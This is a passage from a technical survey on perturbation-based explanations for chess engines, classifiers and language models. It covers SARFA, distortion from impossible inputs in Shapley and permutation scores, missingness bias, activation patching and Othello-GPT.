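*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, an earlier method for explaining why an engine chose a particular move. The paper starts with a position in which Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. The move relies on a white knight on a4, which protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the idea, but older removal methods highlight it because removing it makes every move much worse for White.

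SARFA tries to count only changes that concern the chosen move. It starts with $Q(s,a)$, the engine's estimate of how well things will go if it plays move $a$ in position $s$. It turns these estimates into shares that add up to 1, so that better moves receive larger shares. The share of the chosen move $\hat a$ is

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

The program then removes a piece to get the position $s'$ and calculates how much the chosen move's share falls, $\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$. If the removal makes all moves worse by the same amount, as with White's queen, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero.

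A second quantity checks whether the removal also rearranged the other moves. The program leaves out the chosen move, rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1, and compares them before and after the removal. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are, which is zero when they are identical. The piece's score $S$ combines the two quantities:

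$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose three moves have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the engine plays the first. Removing one piece changes the shares to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The chosen move loses 0.3, but the second move still has twice the share of the third, so $K$ is 1 and the piece scores 0.46. Removing a different piece instead changes the shares to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The chosen move again loses 0.3, but the third move now has a larger share than the second, so $K$ is only 0.65 and the piece scores 0.41.

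All these sums include only moves that are legal both before and after the removal. This keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes any strong new move that the removal makes possible. Removing the piece that makes the chosen move makes that move illegal, so $\Delta p$ has no value unless the programmer adds a special rule.

Puri and colleagues also skip removals that lead to illegal positions, so the king again has no score. They note that SARFA cannot show when an empty square matters, and that scoring pieces one at a time may produce incorrect maps when pieces depend on each other. Its scores are meant to lie between 0 and 1, so they do not mark a piece as a hindrance the way Spinnato's negative score marks the pawn on f4.

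### Forty players and fifteen puzzles

Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people by giving fifteen puzzles to forty chess players rated 1600 to 2000, roughly the level of solid club players. Each puzzle came with no map, a SARFA map, or a map from one of two older methods (Greydanus et al., 2018; Iyer et al., 2018).

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
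| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps and solved them faster. The results have no margins of error. If the 600 answers were split evenly among the four conditions, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap of about 16 points between SARFA and no map. However, each player gave several answers, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than if 600 people had given one answer each.

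Players did worse with the older maps than with no map. In the results reported by Puri and colleagues, players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with the maps by Iyer and colleagues as with no map, although the paper describes those maps as marginally better than none. A map that highlights the wrong pieces can evidently lead players away from solutions they would otherwise have found. All three methods remove pieces and run an engine, so the differences between them come largely from the formula that turns the engine's output into scores.

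The study is good evidence that SARFA's maps are useful for solving puzzles, but much weaker evidence that they correctly describe how the engine chose its move. The engine had already found the solution when the program drew the map, so a map that highlights the pieces involved works as a hint. A strong player could give the same hint by circling those pieces, without knowing anything about the engine.

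A second test has the same limitation. Puri and colleagues asked three experts to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's scores matched the experts' choices better than the older methods did. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that this comparison measures agreement with human reasoning, not the agent's. They also warn that user studies on their own may measure only how convincing a map looks.

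Explanations that differ in correctness can be about equally useful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 200 people. They invented a classifier for simple graphs, so they knew exactly which part of each graph determined its answer. They highlighted a region that overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and asked participants to predict the classifier's answers. Participants did worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some participants predicted the answers well but misunderstood the classifier, describing the wrong pattern when asked what it used.

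Testing directly whether scores are correct requires a reference to compare them with. Mücke and Pfahler (2022), in *Check Mate*, built one from 30 million positions in online games. They trained a network to classify positions as checkmate, an ordinary check or neither, and it was 99% accurate. They then compared several explanation methods with answers derived from the rules of chess. For checkmates, the reference marks every piece whose removal would end the checkmate.

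That definition favours methods that remove pieces. On checkmates, occlusion had a correlation distance of 0.05 from the reference, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no correlation. The methods that use the network's internal gradients and remove nothing ranged from 0.28 to 0.53. Where there was no check, the reference marked the squares that the opponent attacks, and occlusion's distance rose to 1.02. The close match on checkmates suggests that the network usually responds correctly when a piece disappears. It isn't evidence that removing pieces is the right way to explain a checkmate, because that assumption is built into the reference.

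## Why outputs on impossible inputs can distort the scores

The main objection to impossible inputs is an argument in four steps:

1. A removal-based score depends on the model's outputs on perturbed inputs.
2. Some perturbed inputs never occur, and training does not fix the model's outputs on them.
3. Two models can therefore agree on every possible input and still receive different scores.
4. A score may therefore describe behaviour that never appears when people use the model.

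The first step follows from the definition. It has an exact form for occlusion and the Shapley value, because each score is a weighted sum of outputs:

$$\phi_i(f) = \sum_z w_i(z)\, f(z)$$

Here $z$ stands for each input on which the method runs the model $f$. The weight $w_i(z)$ depends on the prediction to be explained, the data and the removal rule, but not on the model. If a second model $g$ agrees with $f$ on every possible input, the terms for those inputs cancel when we subtract one score from the other:

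$$\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g) = \sum_{z\ \text{impossible}} w_i(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]$$

Any difference between the two scores comes from impossible inputs alone. The difference can be large if those inputs carry a lot of weight or if the two models' outputs on them are far apart.

### What training leaves open

How far the second step holds depends on the type of model. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on a set of examples. No example gives the right output for an impossible input, so training doesn't directly correct errors on such inputs. The model's output on them depends on the type of model, the settings its developers chose, the random numbers used at the start of training, and how parameters fitted to real examples happen to affect outputs on other inputs.

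A linear model without interaction terms has one coefficient per feature, and once the data determine the coefficients, they also determine the model's output on every input outside the data. The data constrain the outputs of neural networks and large collections of decision trees on those inputs far less.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example in which the training data contain no information about the perturbed input. Suppose a developer uses a sentiment dictionary to train BERT, a language model, to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a removal method replaces the word with the marker that BERT uses for a hidden word. Since every input is a single word, every removal produces the same perturbed input, the marker alone, which is not in the dictionary.

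Suppose one trained copy of the model gives the marker a 50% chance of being positive and another gives it 90%. If both give "good" a 95% chance, the word scores 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second. The scores could differ this way even if both copies gave the same output for every word in the dictionary.

Whether this is a fault depends on what people want from a score. Off-distribution outputs can be informative for someone who wants to know how the model reacts to strange inputs. An older complaint was that when a model does worse after a removal, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strange input is the cause. Hase and colleagues find this unconvincing for a single trained model, because replacing the features clearly caused the prediction to change. Their own objection is that people who hear that a word is "important" expect to find out how the model learned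 to treat it as evidence, and do not expect the answer to depend on the random numbers at the start of training.

Researchers have also used off-distribution outputs to make an unfair model look fair, as *Variable importance without impossible data* points out.

### A model that outputs 0 on every possible input

The example with three yes/no features can be turned into a proof of the third step. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. Seven of the eight combinations are equally likely, and the eighth, (1,1,0), is impossible. The model is

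$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 (1 - x_3)$$

The model outputs 1 for the impossible input (1,1,0) and 0 for everything else, so it outputs 0 on every possible input. The prediction to explain is the one for (0,0,0).

Mase, Owen and Seiler use this example to illustrate their measure, which gives all three features a score of 0. Marginal removal, which here fills in removed features from the seven possible rows, gives a different result. The last column of the table shows a second model, which outputs 0 everywhere, including on (1,1,0).

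| Features kept | $v(S)$ for $x_1 x_2 (1 - x_3)$ | $v(S)$ for the constant model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 1/7 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Whenever $x_1$ or $x_2$ keeps its value of 0, the product is 0. When no feature is kept, the model runs on the seven possible rows and outputs 0 for each. Only the coalition containing just $x_3$ has a nonzero average. For this coalition, the row (1,1,1) supplies the first two values and the original input supplies $x_3 = 0$, which produces the impossible input (1,1,0). The model outputs 1 for that one row in seven, so the average is 1/7.

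The weights are the same as for the queen and two rooks: 1/3 for joining the empty coalition and 1/6 for joining a coalition of one. The third feature gains 1/7 when it joins the empty coalition. Each of the others loses 1/7 when it joins the third. All other contributions are 0, so the scores are

$$\phi_3 = \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{7} = \frac{1}{21}, \qquad \phi_1 = \phi_2 = \frac{1}{6}\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{7}\right) = -\frac{1}{42}$$

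The constant model scores 0 for all three features. According to the scores, only the other model uses its features, even though no test on real data could tell the two models apart.

If the model output another number $c$ for (1,1,0), the scores would be $c/21$ for the third feature and $-c/42$ for each of the others. A negative $c$ would reverse all the signs, and a $c$ of 1,000 would raise the third feature's score to about 48. The scores would still add up to the correct total, as they do with the default value of 0.5 in chess.

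The size of the distortion also depends on the removal rule. Baseline removal with (1,1,1) as the reference, which is a possible row, gives 1/3 for the third feature and −1/6 for each of the others. Occlusion with the same reference changes one value at a time, so it runs the model only on (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). These rows are all possible, so every score is 0. Similarly, the impossible double check in chess appeared only when two pieces were missing.

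Nonzero scores would be correct if (1,1,0) were as likely as each of the other seven combinations. The model would then output 1 for one real input in eight, and the scores would be −1/12, −1/12 and 1/24. These have the same signs as before, but they would now reflect an output the model produces on real inputs.

### Shuffling correlated features

The calculation proves that distortion can happen, but not that it is common or large. Some of the best-known evidence comes from a statistics paper, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), which studied the permutation test, a method that scores a feature by shuffling its column. The journal version is titled *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), where extrapolation means predicting outside the region that the training data cover.

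Hooker and Mentch generated data from a formula, so that they knew how much each feature mattered:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}$$

Each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first five matter equally. The two statisticians simulated 50 datasets of 2,000 rows. On each, they trained a linear model, a small neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. When the features were independent, the permutation test ranked them correctly for all three models.

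They then gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ a correlation of 0.9 and left the formula unchanged. The test now ranked these two features above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ for the forests and the neural networks, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient. The ranking stayed correct for the linear models. Shuffling produces the same kind of unrealistic rows for every model, so the error also requires a model flexible enough to make bad predictions on those rows.

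A smaller experiment shows how a forest goes wrong. The output is $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ has no effect, but the two features are again strongly correlated. The training points lie close to the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1), leaving the other two corners of the plot almost empty. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many points into those corners.

Each tree divides the plot into rectangles and predicts a point's output by averaging the outputs of the training points in its rectangle. Suppose shuffling moves a point from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The correct output is still 0.1. In some trees, the new point shares a rectangle with training points near (0.1, 0.1), and in others with points near (0.9, 0.9). If half the trees are of each kind, the forest predicts about 0.5, so changing the irrelevant feature has moved the prediction by 0.4. The training data do little to correct this error because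 the two features differ much in only a few rows.

Neural networks had a different problem. Hooker and Mentch compared 100 of them and found that they disagreed much more in the empty corners than near the data, as the second step of the argument implies.

Extrapolation explains only part of the error. Hooker and Mentch add that two features that rise and fall together give a forest a strong joint signal, so its trees use them more often. When the correlation was weak, the error disappeared in larger datasets.

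They also tested the method on real data about hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature seemed important when they shuffled it and used the existing forest, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because the retraining measure scores a feature low if other features carry the same information. The two rankings could therefore differ even without extrapolation.

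### A home worth minus one million dollars

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation. With a correlation of 0.9, shuffling again made $x_1$ and $x_2$ look more important in random forests, but in neural networks their importance stayed close to what it had been with independent features. The networks explained about 99% of the variation in new data, compared with 85% for the forests. How well a neural network has learned the formula may therefore affect whether it overrates correlated features.

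The same paper has a much more extreme example from the Boston housing data, which records home values in thousands of dollars. One model, a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features, explained about 92% of the variation in the test data. For house 63, which is worth 8.8, the model predicts 6.0, but the SHAP score for the tax rate is 448.

A score of 448 makes no sense for a prediction of 6.0. It arises because the perturbed inputs combine this house's values with values from other parts of the data, and the model's outputs on some of these inputs are absurd. One output is about −1,000, or minus one million dollars. The scores still have to add up to the difference between 6.0 and the average prediction, so the other features' scores must total several hundred below zero.

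Shuffling causes a similar problem in this model. When Borgonovo and colleagues shuffled the share of land zoned for large lots, the average squared error rose by about 220. The variance of the home values is only 84, so always predicting the average value would have been much more accurate. When the researchers used replacement values that fitted the other features, the error rose by only 0.72.

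Part of that fall occurs because a replacement that fits the other features usually changes the value less, which has nothing to do with extrapolation. In the ten-feature simulation, this alone reduces the true importance of the correlated features by a factor of about five. The fall in the housing data is about 300-fold, so most of the 220 probably comes from the model's behaviour on unrealistic rows.

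The random forest was much less affected on the housing data, although it had done worst in the simulation. A forest's predictions are averages of outputs from the training data, so they always stay between the lowest and highest home values in that data. A regression with interaction terms has no such limits. Unrealistic inputs can still distort a forest's scores for which of two correlated features matters, but they cannot produce a score of 448 in data like these.

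The results also show that high accuracy on test data does little to prevent distorted scores. The regression was the most accurate of the three models on the housing data, measured by the share of variation explained, but its scores were the most distorted.

### Hidden words and random seeds

Hase and colleagues tested how much the choice of stand-in matters for language models. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two text classification tasks. Each copy had its own random seed, the number that determines its starting weights and the order of its training examples. The researchers then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell.

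One study compared five ways of removing words from a model's input, including deleting them, replacing them with the hidden-word marker, and filling the gaps with plausible words from another language model. Each method removed the same words, so the differences in the model's accuracy came from how they were removed. Filling the gaps with plausible words often lowered accuracy by at least ten percentage points more than the best method did.

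That result is surprising because this method should produce the most natural text. Hase and colleagues treat a loss of accuracy as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. But a plausible new word can also lower accuracy by changing what a sentence means, even if the text looks normal, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

A second comparison isolates the effect of unfamiliar inputs better because it changes the training but removes the same words. Training BERT on texts with missing words as well as complete ones raised its accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 percentage points. Both versions of the model received the same words, so much of the original drop in accuracy came from unfamiliarity and not from missing information.

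The extra training also changed how good the explanations seemed. A common measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's confidence falls when the words an explanation marks as important are removed. A larger fall is supposed to mean a better explanation. On a dataset of yes/no questions, explanations found by random search scored 55.78 with ordinary models but only 31.62 with models trained on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to get when the inputs are off-distribution, because it is then easier to find words whose removal makes the model's confidence collapse.

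These experiments show that unfamiliar inputs affect both predictions and measures of explanation quality. They do not isolate the effect of the random seed. Hase and colleagues argue that the seed must influence outputs on unfamiliar inputs, since the data do not determine those outputs, but they leave the seed's effect on the scores to later research.

Two newer studies have compared scores across seeds. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) used models trained on data from four online courses. The importance scores varied widely when the model's seed changed, and much less when the explanation method's seed changed. However, models with different seeds may also make different predictions for real students, in which case their scores should differ.

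Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained ten copies each of BERT and its successor ModernBERT on meaningless sequences with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. For all six explanation methods they tried, the pattern of highest-scoring positions in the sequence differed between seeds by more than chance would explain. On a task the models could learn, recognising statements about cause and effect, LIME's results depended only slightly on the seed.

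This contrast fits the idea that random factors matter most where the data don't constrain the model. It is not a direct test, because the meaningless sequences came from the same distribution as the training data. The measure also covered 20 positions in the first task and three in the second, so there was less room for disagreement in the second. A direct test would check whether models that agree on real inputs get different scores because of their outputs on perturbed ones.

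### Blacked-out patches

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that when a removal method blacks out parts of a photograph, the black patches hide information and also push the model towards certain answers. They call this effect missingness bias.

The main experiment compared two image classifiers on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which needs a complete grid of pixels, so the researchers turned the removed patches black. ViT-S is a vision transformer. It processes an image as a set of separate patches, so they could leave out the removed ones.

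As more patches turned black, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A black and white grid looks a little like a crossword, so the model seemed to be classifying the mask. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first. The transformer's prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class.

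The comparison changes both the type of network and the way of removing patches, but another result helps to separate their effects. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, its predictions became much more stable under the same masks. As with BERT, this suggests that much of the original problem arose because the network had not been trained on such images.

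The bias carried over into explanations. The researchers ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the regions it ranked most important. The regions for different colours agreed little more than random selections would. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because leaving a patch out involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they were correct.

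Some of ResNet-50's disagreement may have a simpler cause than unfamiliar inputs. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, points out that an important region can receive a low score if it already matches the fill colour. For example, covering a black cat with black changes the image very little. Different fill colours would therefore favour different regions even if the model handled every altered image sensibly.

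A second test is harder to explain this way. Jain and colleagues removed the regions that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. If an explanation is good, removing the regions it ranks highest should change the prediction sooner than removing random ones. For ResNet-50, LIME explanations made for that model did no better than explanations made for a different model or chosen at random, because the black patches changed the prediction at about the same rate wherever they were. For the transformer, the explanations made for that model worked best.

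Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same bias in medical data. A vision transformer correctly detected a tumour in one brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts of the image and left the tumour visible. Vision transformers can therefore still show this bias when patches are blacked out. Jain and colleagues avoided it by leaving the patches out instead.

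Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by how much the overall frequency of each answer shifts when parts of the input are missing. Some shift is reasonable, because a model should answer "healthy" more often when the tumour is hidden. But the bias persisted when they did not cover the central patches, which are the most likely to contain the tumour.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on medical questions, and XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees, on tables of patient data. In all three kinds of data, a simple linear adjustment of the model's outputs greatly reduced the bias. A fixed adjustment could not correct errors that varied at random from one input to the next, so much of the distortion must be a consistent shift towards certain answers.

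XGBoost can handle missing values directly, without replacing them. On two of the three tabular datasets, the bias was worse with this built-in option than with replacing missing values with averages.

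## When an impossible input does no harm

The argument against impossible inputs assumes that only training determines the model's outputs on them. In chess, the rules determine the correct result even for an impossible position. Who wins with perfect play depends on where the pieces are, whose turn it is and a few extra facts such as castling rights, and hardly at all on how the position arose.

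In the double check that no move could have given, rooks on a8 and e1 both attack the black king on e8. With the knight and pawn removed, Black has only a king. It can escape to d7 or f7, but White then wins easily with the two rooks. A chess engine such as Stockfish can work this out because it searches moves and replies from whatever valid position it receives. Any competent engine would give the same answer, so this coalition does not add an arbitrary number to a Shapley value.

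This only works if the engine accepts the position. Even then, a strange position can mislead Stockfish, which uses a small neural network to judge the positions where its search stops. The risk is greater in short searches like those used to produce Spinnato's scores.

### Networks that learn from played games

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network that picks chess moves without searching, and so relies entirely on what it learned in training. They used about 525 million positions from online games, each labelled with Stockfish's preferred move, but left out positions that only pawn promotion can produce, such as a board with three white queens. They then tested the network on those positions.

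The network did well on puzzles of this kind. It made a legal move 99.6% of the time and chose Stockfish's top move 67.7% of the time, compared with 100% and 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. It did much worse on invented boards where White had two to four rooks and up to 15 knights. Some of these boards are unreachable, because a player who starts with two knights and eight pawns can never have more than ten knights. The network's moves were still legal 90.2% of the time, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best. If such a board has about 80 legal moves, choosing among them at random would do nearly as well. This comparison may slightly understate the quality of the network's play, since many moves could win with so many extra pieces.

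The same researchers entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. The network came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, a variant that starts with the back-rank pieces shuffled. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish plays both games the same way because it searches for the best move each time.

A model may also perform badly on positions that legal play can reach. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a language model on the written moves of 16 million human games. The model won 69.6% of its games against Stockfish's weakest level, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. Karvonen attributes the drop to the model predicting the moves of weak players after such an opening. When he strengthened the model's internal signal for playing skill,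 it won 43.2% of the games with random openings. This means that much of the drop was not due to an inability to play the positions.

Some networks also take the preceding positions as input. *How Leela uses history planes* (Cooke, 2018) reports a test in which Leela's network gave a bishop move a probability of 19.3% with those positions and 0.31% without them, although the board was the same.

### What the score is supposed to describe

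Whether an impossible input does harm also depends on what someone wants to learn from the score. A chess student who asks why White is winning wants to understand the position and uses the engine to measure it, so an unreachable board does no harm if the engine evaluates it correctly. A correct evaluation is not enough for a researcher who wants to understand how a network chose its move.

An attribution score can describe a model's formula or its behavior on real inputs, and these can differ. The model $x_1 x_2 (1 - x_3)$ outputs 0 on every possible input, yet marginal removal gave its third feature a nonzero score. The score is reasonable as a description of the formula, because changing the third feature changes the output when the first two are 1, but it is wrong as a description of the model's predictions on real inputs. An engineer testing what happens when a form contains contradictory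 entries needs to understand the formula, while a person who wants to know why a lender refused them needs to understand the predictions on real inputs.

### Changing a network's internal activity

Researchers face the same problem when they alter a network's activations (the numbers each layer computes) instead of its input. Ablation replaces some activations with zero or another neutral value, while activation patching replaces them with the values from a run on a different input.

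*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used both techniques on Leela's network, which keeps separate activations for each square of the board. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original. The important square was often the one where a piece would land two moves later, counting each player's turn as a move. Copying that square's activations in a middle layer lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

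After such a patch, the network uses 63 squares from one position and one from another, a combination that perhaps no single position would produce.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call internal states outside the network's natural range divergent. They prove with a simple example that patching can create them. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural states fill a circle of radius $r$ around zero. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on the edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

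$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

The patched state is therefore outside the circle, although both of its coordinates came from natural states. Grant and colleagues also prove that, in general, patching always stays within the natural states only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. Marginal removal can create impossible inputs in the same way.

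They then measured divergence in language models for three common kinds of edit:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the average difference between two kinds of input to the activations.
- **Sparse autoencoders** replace the activations with a reconstruction made from a small number of learned features.
- **Distributed alignment search** learns which part of the activations represents a chosen variable, then swaps that part between two runs.

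Grant and colleagues compared the edited states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the edited states would have to move, on average, to match the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

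Some divergence is harmless because the rest of the network ignores it. If a network uses only the sum of two activations, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other changes nothing, however strange the new state is. Grant and colleagues call the set of such changes the behavioural null-space:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X \,\}$$

Here $\psi$ is the computation that follows the edit, $X$ is the set of states under consideration, and $v$ is a change to the activations. The same reasoning applies to inputs. If a lender's model ignores life stage, pairing an age of 22 with the life stage "middle" cannot distort any score.

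Even this kind of divergence is harmless only for some claims. A change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, which could mislead a researcher studying that layer.

Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, $h_1$ to $h_4$, that feed into three units:

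$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than zero. Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). A researcher who thinks this difference represents "A" can test this by adding the difference to the class B states.

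| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to "A", but the first does so only through $u_3$, which is never active for a natural state of either class. We therefore learn nothing from the first edit about how the network normally recognises class A, even though the test seems to confirm the idea.

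Grant and colleagues propose moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and checking whether the answer is still "A". In the first case it is not, which they take as confirmation that the edit worked through divergence. However, the second edited state moves to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero, so the check also rejects the edit that used a normal unit. This can happen because the average of two natural states need not behave like either of them.

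A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the edited network answers "A" when a context value is below 0.75 and a third class, "C", when it is above 0.75. Without the edit, the network would not answer "C" for any context value below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the switch to "C".

### Keeping edits close to natural activity

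Grant and colleagues' remedy changes how distributed alignment search learns its edits and leaves the network itself alone. The search normally rewards edits that produce the expected answer. They add a penalty for edited states that are far from a natural target:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h^* \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h^*)\right)$$

Here $\hat h$ is the edited state, and $h^*$ is the average of natural states that already have the values the edit is supposed to set. The cosine measures how closely their directions match, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty.

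In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the edits' success rate. In a small artificial task, training edits on a modified penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. These edits also worked better on classes the search had not used.

One limit of the remedy is that it reduces harmless as well as pernicious divergence. The researchers also tested the modified version only on simple artificial tasks, and they warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the divergence is smaller.

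Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with three units. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, the second is connected to the output but is always inactive, and the third varies with the input and affects the output. Patching along a direction that combines the first two activates the second, and the output changes just as if the researcher had patched the third. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a learned edit of this kind never moves the state further than the distance between the two natural states involved, so researchers can't detect the problem from the size of the edit.

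Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this on a larger scale. They added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then switched the pathways off to see which edits had succeeded only because of them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", those edits tended to be closer to natural activity than the edits that succeeded without the pathways.

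Their alternative is to look at what happens after the edit. They limit each later unit to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measure how much support for the answer disappears. When the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal ranges, this test ranked a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time. When each unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% on the three larger models, compared with 50% for guessing. The example with three yes/no features had the same difficulty.

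Liu and Chen also looked for natural hidden pathways in models they had not modified. With standard edits, at most 0.8% of successes depended on units outside their normal ranges. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task looked suspicious when they barred the search from the most obvious directions. These figures don't include pathways that keep every unit in range, which the test almost always misses.

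### Impossible boards inside Othello-GPT

The Othello-GPT experiments deliberately created impossible internal states. In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, never a board, but its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the state of each square from the model's activations. In the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of the squares.

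To test whether the model used this internal board, they adjusted the model's activations until the probe classified one square differently. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They did this for 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that are impossible. For example, no game can produce a disc surrounded by empty squares, because every new disc has to touch an existing one.

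For a board with ten legal moves, the researchers took the model's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it. With the adjustment, this error count averaged 0.12 on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones. Without it, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59. Each illegal move on the list adds two to the count because it also leaves out a legal move, so 0.06 means about three illegal moves per hundred unreachable boards, compared with about 130 without the adjustment.

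Li and colleagues also used these adjustments to make saliency maps, changing one square of the internal board at a time and recording how much the probability of a move fell. The maps highlighted the discs that made the move legal and almost nothing else, which is what a correct explanation should show for a model that learned only which moves are legal.

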